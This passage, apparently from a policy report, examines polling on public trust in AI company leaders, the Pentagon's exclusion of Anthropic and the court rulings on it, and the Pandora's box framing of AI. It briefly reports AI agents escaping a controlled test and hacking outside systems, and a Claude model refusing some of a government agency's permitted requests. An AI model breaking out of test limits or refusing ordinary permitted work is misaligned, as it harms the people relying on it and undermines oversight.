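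The option to choose neither party is crucial for measuring trust. Half the people in the ABC poll rejected both parties. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, which on its own would wrongly suggest that the public is divided between two parties it trusts.

People who answer "neither" when asked which party they trust may want checks on power, such as an independent regulator, but they could equally want a better party or a leader they admire with wide powers. Responses to Annenberg's question about who should take the lead are similarly ambiguous. In early 2026, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure. Experiments that ask people to choose between different kinds of regulator can test the explanation more directly. In the surveys, the main evidence for it is that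 many people want the government to restrain AI companies even when they doubt the government, the companies and both parties.

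## What surveys find about trust in the leaders of AI companies

About a quarter of Americans trust the people who run AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That poll asked about the leaders as a group. Polls that name individual leaders are harder to interpret because many respondents know little or nothing about those leaders.

### Leaders as a group

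In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults conducted between 24 and 27 September 2026, 3% said they had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% none at all. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the dates, the sample size and a margin of error of 3.5 points, and its other figures match the university's release. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that Quinnipiac phoned a random sample of adults for its previous AI poll, in March. If it did the same in September, the results don't depend on people who volunteer for online surveys.

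The 45% with no trust at all is more than twice the 21% who told Pew in February that they had no confidence at all in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. People may judge the leaders more harshly than the companies, but the gap could also arise because Pew used a different scale and asked about a particular task.

The September interviews followed weeks of alarming news. OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company. A researcher at Anthropic had resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Such news could have lowered trust in the leaders, but Quinnipiac's release gives no earlier figure for comparison. Opinion hardly changed on a question that Quinnipiac did repeat. In March, 55%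 thought that AI does more harm than good in daily life, and 53% expected this in September.

Quinnipiac also found that 91% of adults thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. When asked about making developers meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, 86% supported it and 9% opposed it. Distrust of the leaders can't explain all of that support. Since 24% trusted the leaders, at least 10% of respondents (24 + 86 − 100), or about two in five of those who trusted the leaders, also supported the standards.

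When Quinnipiac offered four options for how fast American companies should develop AI, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. A week earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. The two results are compatible because Quinnipiac's option was a pause that would end once safety could be evaluated. CBS also found that most people think the United States must develop AI faster than China, which is hard to combine with slowing down.

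Other September polls found smaller majorities for caution. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. The rest were unsure or didn't answer, so about four in five of those who took a side favoured slowing. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an AP-NORC finding that 64% held that view. None of these questions covered who should slow development, so someone could want a slower pace and still leave that decision to the companies.

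### Nine named leaders

In August 2026, the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab published a survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the survey asked "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" and listed nine men. Most respondents distrusted every one of them. The table combines the trust ratings in TechSpot's account of the poll with the Forbes wealth estimates in Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*.

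| Leader | Company | Trust him to act responsibly on AI | Estimated wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% | $1.3 billion |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% | $3.3 billion |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, which includes xAI | 30% | $889.9 billion |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% | $198.8 billion |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia, which makes AI chips | Between 26% and 29% | $193.5 billion |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26% | $1.3 billion |
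| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% | $15.5 billion |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir, which sells data systems to governments | 21% | $31.9 billion |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% | $15.9 billion |

Gizmodo reported that about 75% of respondents distrust Altman, while Wilkins reported 69%, which fits TechSpot's report that 31% trust him. The differences between Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg are too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size, but the 16-point gap between Nadella and Karp is large enough to matter.

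The answer options matter more than the ranking. For each leader with both figures, trust and distrust add up to 100%, so respondents probably had no way to say that they didn't know who someone was, or the published results left those people out. If respondents had to choose, a person who had never heard of Amodei would have had good reason to pick "don't trust", since she knew nothing in his favour. Her answer would look the same as one from someone who had followed his career and thought him dishonest.

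### The problem of unknown names

Many Americans don't recognise the AI companies. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a March survey that asked 2,187 registered voters which companies on a list they had heard of. At least 92% knew each of the older giants, such as Google and Meta, while 74% had heard of OpenAI, 54% of Nvidia, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI. Only 1.8% claimed to know Moros, an invented company included to catch careless answers.

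People who recognise a company's name may also have no view of its chief executive. Morning Consult's surveys from about the same time found that only 27% of Americans had an opinion of Anthropic, and probably fewer could have named Amodei. Musk is the exception because he was famous long before he founded xAI.

A Morning Consult poll for the campaign group Tech Oversight shows how much results can depend on the way pollsters handle names that respondents don't know. In December 2025, Morning Consult asked 1,800 registered voters for their overall opinion of Zuckerberg and of Altman. Unlike the CNBC poll, this one included "don't know/no opinion" as an answer.

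| | Altman | Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 467 | 599 |
| Unfavourable | 533 | 882 |
| Don't know or no opinion | 801 | 320 |
| Favourable, as a share of all respondents | 26% | 33% |
| Unfavourable, as a share of all respondents | 30% | 49% |
| Net rating among all respondents | −4 | −16 |
| Favourable, as a share of those with an opinion | 47% | 40% |

Altman trails Zuckerberg by 7 points among all respondents (467/1,801 against 599/1,801) but leads him by 6 when only people with an opinion of each man are counted (467/1,000 against 599/1,481). The share of all respondents measures how many admirers a man has now, which matters if he wants public support in a dispute with a government, while the share of those with an opinion measures how he strikes people who have formed a view of him.

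Neither figure predicts what the 801 undecided voters would think of Altman if they learned more about him. His favourable share would stay at 26% if they all came to dislike him and rise to 70% if they all came to like him. He would need to win over about 54% of them to have a majority. The 47% is a good forecast only if the undecided would split the same way as voters who already have an opinion.

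People who have an opinion of an AI company's leader may not represent the public, because people who know these companies differ from people who don't. Alvarez and colleagues found that Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely than those with at most a high-school education, and men were about 12 points more likely than women. A rating of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei that left out people without an opinion would therefore give extra weight to Democrats, highly educated people, and men. The rating could change as he became better known, even if nobody changed their mind.

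Polls that force people to choose between two options can make distrust look more widespread than it is. In the December poll, 30% of voters viewed Altman unfavourably. If those with no opinion had been given only two options and had all chosen the negative one, that share would have risen to 74%, close to the 69% in the CNBC poll. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the two polls covered different age groups and asked different questions.

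Even two polls for the same sponsor can disagree widely. In June 2025, Tech Oversight (2025) reported net ratings of −36 for Altman and −59 for Zuckerberg. Six months later, the ratings were −4 and −16. Differences in wording or sampling are a more likely cause than a real recovery of that size. Altman had the better net rating both times, so the order of the two men is more reliable than either man's score.

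### Reputation and party

The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the most visible companies in America rather than those of their leaders, but its results by party help show how far politics affects opinion of the industry. Axios reports that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, says that the big technology companies leaned left in his surveys for a decade, and that the AI companies, except Anthropic, have since moved to the right.

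Anthropic ranked 15th overall in 2026, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Democrats' and Republicans' scores for Anthropic differed by only 1 point, even though the company had angered the Trump administration earlier that year by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Perhaps the dispute pleased some Republicans as well as Democrats, or perhaps few Republicans had heard of it.

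Companies with narrow partisan gaps generally had better reputations, but the ranking can't show whether the partisan division or the poor reputation came first. A company may lose standing when one party adopts it as an ally, and a company that people already dislike may be an easier target for partisan attacks.

### Character, company, wealth or politics

Someone who says she distrusts Zuckerberg may mean that he is dishonest, that Facebook harmed her children, that nobody should be so rich, or that he is too close to the president. A single rating combines these reasons, but existing polls allow rough checks on each.

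Wealth explains little of the difference in trust between leaders. Musk is nearly 700 times as rich as Pichai on the Forbes estimates, yet slightly more respondents trusted Musk. Across the nine leaders in the CNBC poll, the rank correlation between wealth and trust is about −0.1, where −1 would mean the richer leader was always less trusted and 0 would mean there was no relation. But all nine are billionaires, so respondents who dislike billionaires could have marked all of them down equally. This is plausible because 46% of respondents in the same poll had a favourable view of democratic socialism. To test it, pollsters would need to include some leaders of modest means.

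Judgements of companies seem to matter more. Karp and Thiel both represent Palantir, whose work for immigration authorities and the military is controversial, and their ratings are only 2 points apart. Views of Facebook may explain much of Zuckerberg's rating. Russell Brandom, an editor at the news site TechCrunch, argues that people's experience of social media is a large part of why they resist the industry's plans for AI, according to Common Dreams (2026). Yet Altman scored higher than Amodei in the CNBC poll, although Anthropic ranks far above OpenAI for reputation. This might be because of differences in age between the two samples, or because Amodei is little known.

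Politics clearly affects opinion of the companies and probably affects opinion of their leaders, but party loyalty doesn't fully explain the effect. Tech Oversight's June 2025 poll found that a majority of Trump voters thought technology executives who had moved towards the president were putting on an act. The group's summary of this result is hostile to the executives, but if the finding is right, some voters are judging the leaders' character and object to their insincerity even when they share the politics the leaders profess.

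In a social media post that August, Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and said that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry for reasons that go back decades. This explanation suits an AI executive because it spreads the blame widely. Polling of young adults gives it some support. In another Generation Lab poll of 18- to 34-year-olds that month, 36% trusted neither party to bring down the cost of living, compared with 26% who chose the Democrats and 22% who chose the Republicans, according to Axios' *Youth poll* (2026). But general distrust can't explain why Nadella's rating was nearly twice Karp's. Most of the young people in the CNBC poll also still wanted some authority to set the rules for AI, with 40% choosing the federal government and 36% an independent body of experts, while 8% wanted no regulation.

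Polls about motives come closer to measuring perceived character, although they usually cover companies rather than their leaders. In a May survey of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies and developers wanted to gain power, and 71% thought they wanted scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% believed both. These respondents suspected developers of wanting something for themselves but didn't see them as simply malicious. In Quinnipiac's March poll, only 5% said the organisations driving AI development represented their interests, and 47% said they did not. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, these answers point to doubts about benevolence more than ability.

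Some people also doubt the developers' ability. For its *Focus Poll* (2026), the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults answering questions about AI aloud and in their own words. A few said, without prompting, that the people building AI don't seem to feel in control of it. Open questions like these reveal concerns that a list of names with two answer choices would miss, but a few remarks can't show how common a concern is.

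Pollsters could separate the explanations with fairly simple experiments. They could add an invented executive to the list, as Alvarez and colleagues added an invented company. If 65% of respondents said they didn't trust the invented executive, the same result for Nadella would not be evidence of what people think of him in particular. Pollsters could also show half the sample each leader's name alone and the other half the name with the company, to measure how much the company affects trust. To test wealth and politics, they could describe a fictional founder, randomly vary his fortune and political donations, and ask respondents whether they would trust him to decide when a powerful model is safe to release.

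Character is harder to isolate, because most respondents know little about it beyond what they read in the news, such as reports that OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023 and reinstated him days later. A change of chief executive would help, because if the successor soon has the same rating, respondents were probably judging the company. Apple recently changed its leadership, so its new chief executive's rating could be compared with Tim Cook's net rating of −14 in Tech Oversight's June 2025 poll.

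## How governments show trust or distrust in AI developers

Researchers can study a government's trust in AI developers by asking officials and legislators what they think, or by observing what the government does. Both methods are complicated by the fact that a government seldom has a single opinion. In 2026, one part of the American government called Anthropic a threat to national security while other parts were discussing how to use its newest model.

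### Asking officials

There is very little direct evidence of how much officials trust AI companies. Pollsters ask the public about these companies several times a year, but no one seems to regularly ask legislators or civil servants whether they trust them. Officials' trust therefore can't be compared with the public's.

Surveying legislators is difficult partly because there are so few of them. Congress has 535 voting members. If a random 50 of them answered a question and split evenly, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, even after correcting for the share of Congress they make up. In practice, the 50 who replied would not be a random sample, and staff might fill in the form for them. Legislators also have more reason than ordinary respondents to answer less candidly, because they have to consider their donors and party.

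Court briefs offer weak but interesting evidence of how officials view AI developers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting the company from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, from former national security officials, and from 149 former judges. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in October former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former officials argued that Anthropic's position helps the United States keep its lead in AI. These people volunteered their views and no longer hold office, so nobody can estimate from their briefs what serving officials think. Someone may also oppose the government's use of a law without particularly trusting the company it was used against.

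### Signs in what governments do

Officials rarely answer surveys about whether they trust AI developers, so most evidence of government trust comes from what governments do. Each of the usual signs has an innocent or cynical explanation that has little to do with trust.

| What the government does | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the company's systems | Officials expect the product to work | No other supplier is as good, or officials test everything themselves |
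| Accepts the company's word | Officials expect it to keep its promises | They lack the power or the wish to demand more |
| Demands information | Officials don't want to depend on what the company volunteers | The law puts the same questions to every company |
| Requires outside checks | Officials want evidence from someone else | Such checks are routine in the industry |
| Investigates the company | Officials suspect that it has done wrong | They are answering public pressure, or pursuing an opponent |
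| Excludes the company | Officials think it dangerous to depend on it | They want to punish it or favour a rival |

Buying a developer's AI is the sign of government trust that people most easily misread, because military buyers monitor their suppliers closely. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Defense Department handled Anthropic before the two fell out. The department's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model before approving it for use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. A customer with these protections still relies on its supplier, but it needs to trust the supplier less than a customer who installs the software without checking it.

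### From supplier to supply-chain risk

Most of what follows comes from the same court order, which relies largely on undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision.

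In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that Claude could not yet be relied on to conduct autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company objected to surveillance partly on the grounds that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier if Anthropic was the wrong one.

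Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's abilities and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said that the department had many other vendors and would never let any of them hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats rested on conflicting judgments, that Anthropic was too dangerous to use and that it was too important to do without.

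Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some were given six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and contrasted the president and the American people with "unelected tech executives".

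The formal designation followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, explained the reasoning in a four-page memorandum. He warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be depending on a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. He said the risk had grown because Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, had become hostile in the press, and had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The last claim referred to a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to another contractor. Amodei had already told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

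On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

The label quickly led more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with worries about being associated with the company. Anthropic estimated that if all the bans stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

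### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. By then the government had dropped its main technical argument. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect. The only remaining factor specific to Anthropic was that officials did not "trust" it, and the government's evidence for that was mainly the company's public criticism.

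Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures and that the wrong official had written the risk assessment. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she did not order the department to buy Claude. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her statement that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

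The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard Anthropic's challenge to the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed one company's possible financial losses against having courts manage military purchasing during a war, and thought the balance favoured the government. On 25 September a panel rejected the challenge by two votes to one.

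| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | FASCSA |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did its procedural errors matter? | Yes | No; the majority called them harmless |
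| Outcome | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from the department's systems and contract work lawful |

The different wording of the two statutes explains why both rulings can stand. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the appeals court distinguished Lin's reasoning about the statute instead of rejecting it. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions". But he read FASCSA as applying regardless of intentions, and on that reading, training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough to count as manipulating how the product works.

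But the courts also disagreed about the government's motive, which no difference in wording can explain. Lin thought the government would not have gone so far if Anthropic had kept quiet. The majority in Washington thought the government acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic refused the term and publicised its refusal in the same few weeks, so the timing fits either account.

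They also drew different lessons from the times Claude had refused to help. The majority cited such refusals as evidence that the model might fail in a crisis. Lin's order says that the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using in 2025, refused some of the agency's requests, and that Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The version built for national security customers is a different model, and Lin found that the usage policy for military work was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could, in theory, supply an altered version later. The same is true of every developer that supplies its own models.

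Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had written FASCSA to address sabotage. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her as saying the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

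On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

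For now, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's order still blocks the wider bans. According to Mondaq, contractors do not have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

### Relying on a supplier and obeying one

The department and Anthropic both treated two questions as one. The first was whether Anthropic would deliver a model that worked as promised, which the department needed to know. The second was whether a private supplier should set limits on what an elected government may do with that model, and the department objected to such limits.

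Tests can help settle how reliable a model is, but they can't show who ought to set its limits. Suppose Anthropic could prove that Claude does everything a commander asks except for two kinds of task, which it always refuses. The department could predict exactly what Claude would do and plan around the gaps, but Hegseth would presumably still object to Anthropic limiting the government. Suppose instead that a rival accepts "all lawful uses", but its model sometimes mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher. Nobody should depend on that model, even though the rival doesn't claim a right to limit the government.

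Michael's memorandum conflates the fear that Anthropic might disable Claude in mid-operation, which concerns reliability, with the complaint that its terms were stricter than the law, which concerns authority. By listing the complaint as something that raised the "risk level", the memorandum treats a disagreement over who decides as a security defect. The majority in Washington did something similar on more careful legal grounds. If a product is risky whenever it may decline to do what the government wants, any restriction on use makes its supplier unreliable by definition. Henderson saw that a contractor would then have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

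Anthropic also mixed the questions. Its objection to autonomous weapons was largely a warning about its own product, such as any manufacturer might give, and better models could make that warning unnecessary. It objected to mass surveillance partly because of its view of what the law should forbid. Improving Claude would not resolve that objection and might make the surveillance more effective.

The two sides were closer in principle on who had authority than their language suggested. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. They disputed whether refusing to supply something amounts to making the decision. Anthropic could say that its limits were narrow and known in advance, and that a shop that refuses to sell a customer a gun hasn't taken control of his household. Hegseth's remark that he had many other vendors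 supports this, because a supplier has no veto if the buyer can replace it.

The government had a better argument than its social media posts conveyed. Rebuilding a military system around another model may take months, and a commander cannot switch suppliers in the middle of an operation. Michael claimed that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to either limit. Anthropic may have intended this as flexibility, but an officer could reasonably hear it as a requirement to ask a company before acting. The argument would be stronger still if one developer had abilities that no other could match, because its refusal to sell would then come close to a veto, whatever the developer intended.

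An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight, since voters can remove it. That claim doesn't entitle it to whatever product it wants on whatever terms. It has to act within the powers legislators have given it, and the lawsuits were about whether it had done so.

### Promises, inquiries and requests for information

Governments also took milder steps towards AI developers. Oversight became more urgent in 2026 because of incidents in which AI agents went beyond the limits of a test and broke into outsiders' computer systems.

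The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so it depends on the companies' willingness to keep their promises. Of the signs in the table above, it comes closest to accepting a company's word. But the administration may have settled for it without believing the companies, either because it dislikes regulation or because it wanted something to announce quickly while a law was out of reach. The Accord came four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion of Anthropic. An administration can accept the industry's safety promises and refuse to depend on one company in war without contradicting itself. But the Accord and the exclusion also fit an administration that is lenient with companies in general and harsh with those that defy it.

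The inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency for consumer protection and competition, implies less willingness to take companies at their word. An agency satisfied with a company's own account would have little reason to investigate. The inquiry does not establish wrongdoing, since investigators open cases to find out whether there was any. It also makes the American government's attitude to AI companies harder to describe, since the FTC was investigating the industry while the White House was accepting voluntary commitments.

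The Australian parliamentary hearing on OpenAI's delayed disclosure may reveal more about trust because its subject was narrower. Outsiders depend on developers to tell them about failures that happen in private, so when a company reports a problem late, they have reason to doubt its integrity and wonder what else they haven't heard. Delays can have innocent causes, such as the time it takes to establish what happened, and a hearing lets legislators ask about them in public. Members of a parliament also enjoy being seen to question a famous company, so harsh words at a hearing are a poor measure of how much they distrust it.

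The European Commission's information requests are even harder to interpret as signs of trust or distrust, because regulators question companies they respect as well as companies they suspect. A request sent to a single developer after an incident would suggest doubt about that developer, as would a decision to verify its answers independently. Without such details, a request mostly shows that the Commission would rather require companies to answer than depend on their goodwill. O'Neill's account of accountability suggests that this is sensible whether or not a company is trustworthy.

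### From action back to trust

The Anthropic case is a good test of whether exclusion is evidence of distrust, because it left an unusually full record of what officials wrote and did. If officials had feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models, they would probably have written about it before the dispute began. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute had become public. For two years before that, the same restrictions had been in force, and Anthropic had received security clearances and praise.

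The breadth of the measures also counts against a purely protective motive. A worry about military software might justify removing Claude from military systems, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells the army boots should be unable to use Claude for its payroll, or why the federal housing finance agency had to cancel its subscription. The narrower FASCSA exclusion, which covers the department and its contract work, fits the stated worry much better. A cautious reader could therefore accept that some officials had a real concern about Claude and still think the president and Hegseth went far beyond it.

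It also matters whether the government treated similar suppliers alike. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", and she and Katsas suggested that unpredictable technology combined with a lack of trust in the vendor might justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. All large models are unpredictable, so the case for singling out Anthropic depends on a difference between vendors. The government could point to Anthropic's stated willingness to restrict what its customers do, which the other vendors had apparently not shown. That difference is relevant, but it returns the argument to the question of authority, because a company that announces its limits in advance has given no sign that it would secretly add others.

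Lin gave some weight to the government's later dealings with Anthropic, which she considered inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. In April 2026 Amodei had constructive talks with senior White House officials about Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Her inference is reasonable but not conclusive. An agency might let Mythos search for weaknesses in software, where engineers can check each result, and still not want Claude in a weapon. Michael's "very close" email is harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The government told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If Michael believed that, he had little reason to be pleased at the prospect of a better contract, because it would not have protected the government.

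National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, an opinion article from April, calls the label "plain old bullying" and cites officials' decision to let employees keep using Claude after Lin's first order as further proof. This is weak evidence because the order required the government to stop enforcing its ban, so complying with it doesn't show what the government would have preferred.

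A government's continued use of a developer's product does not necessarily mean that it trusts the developer. The department described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat while requiring it to keep providing Claude for up to six months. Anthropic's lawyers called this a contradiction, but the department may have required it because it had built Claude into its work and could not replace it immediately.

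## The Pandora's box frame and its effect on opinion

People often compare AI to Pandora's box, which released harms that nobody could put back. Several research teams have tested whether alarming descriptions of AI change what people think of it. Their experiments found small effects on support for AI, and hardly any measured trust in the companies that make it.

### Hesiod's jar

The story comes from the Greek poet Hesiod, who lived around 700 BC. In his *Works and Days*, Zeus punishes humanity because Prometheus has stolen fire for them. He has the gods make a woman, Pandora, and sends her to Prometheus's brother Epimetheus, who accepts her although Prometheus has warned him never to take a gift from Zeus. Pandora opens a jar and releases toil and disease, which have wandered among people ever since. Only Hope is still inside when she closes it. The jar became a box in the sixteenth century,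 when Erasmus retold the story in Latin.

In Hesiod's poem, nobody forbids Pandora to open the jar, and everything happens as Zeus planned. Epimetheus is the one who ignores a warning. Modern speakers usually picture a curious or reckless person who could have left the jar closed, which suits an argument about responsibility better than Hesiod's version does. Scholars disagree about whether Hope stays in the jar to be kept safe for people or to be kept from them.

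### Frames for science and technology

A frame is a storyline that conveys what an issue is about and what follows from it. Communication researchers take the idea from the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, who in 1987 called a frame "a central organizing idea or story line" that gives meaning to a series of events. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) is one paper that draws on their work. Two journalists can both report the release of an AI model accurately but stress different facts, so that one presents it as a medical advance and the other as a gamble.

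Nisbet (2009), in *Communicating Climate Change*, argues that all information is framed. He distinguishes a frame from the devices that evoke it, such as catchphrases, pictures and allusions. The phrase "Pandora's box" and a photograph of the Terminator are both devices. The frame is the story of a technology that escapes control, which a speaker can tell without using either device.

Gamson and Modigliani classified such storylines in a study of the nuclear energy debate, and later researchers extended the classification to other sciences. Nisbet and Scheufele's *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues* describes most of the types in the table. The counts are from Obozintsev's 2018 master's thesis, *From Skynet to Siri*, which examined 64 items about AI from three American newspapers and CNN. An item could contain several frames.

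| Frame | What the issue is about | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Social progress | Solving problems and improving lives | 43 |
| Pandora's box, Frankenstein's monster or runaway science | Possible catastrophe, or a technology already out of control | 21 |
| Conflict and strategy | Who is ahead in a contest among elites | 20 |
| Economic development | Investment, markets and competitiveness | 15 |
| Scientific uncertainty | What experts know and don't know | 12 |
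| Morality | Right and wrong, and limits that people should respect | 8 |
| Public accountability | Who owns and controls the technology, and whether they use power responsibly | 5 |
| Middle way | A compromise between opposed camps | 2 |

These counts are rough. Obozintsev gives the share of social progress items as 57%, but 43 out of 64 is 67%, so one of her figures must be wrong. She had a second person code a fifth of the sample, and warns that the coders' agreement on the Pandora's box frame may have been largely due to chance.

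Suppose a company is about to release a model that can design new drugs. A journalist using the social progress frame would write about the patients it might save. One using the Pandora's box frame would write about what else people could design with it. One using the public accountability frame would ask who approved the release and who could have stopped it. The public accountability frame is the closest to the question of who should govern AI, but it was one of the rarest in Obozintsev's sample. Pete Hegseth used it when he complained about "unelected tech executives", because he objected to who held the power.

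People can use the same frame to argue for or against a technology. Brewer and colleagues point out that the public accountability frame can justify public funding of AI research, for national security, or a ban on government agencies using facial recognition, to prevent racial discrimination. The Pandora's box frame usually counts against a technology, but the course of action it supports depends on which version of the story the speaker tells.

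### Keep it shut, or it is already open

Nisbet and Scheufele include two messages with opposite advice in their Pandora's box category. One is a "call for precaution in face of possible impacts or catastrophe", which assumes that action can still prevent harm. The other is fatalism, which they explain as "action is futile, path is chosen, no turning back".

Anyone who accepts that AI calls for precaution has to decide whether the gatekeeper should be a company, a government or someone else. Fatalists, who believe nobody can stop the technology, see no point in having one. Their view is useful to a developer that wants to be left alone, because it can then say that releasing its next model changes very little and that its critics would do better to help people adapt.

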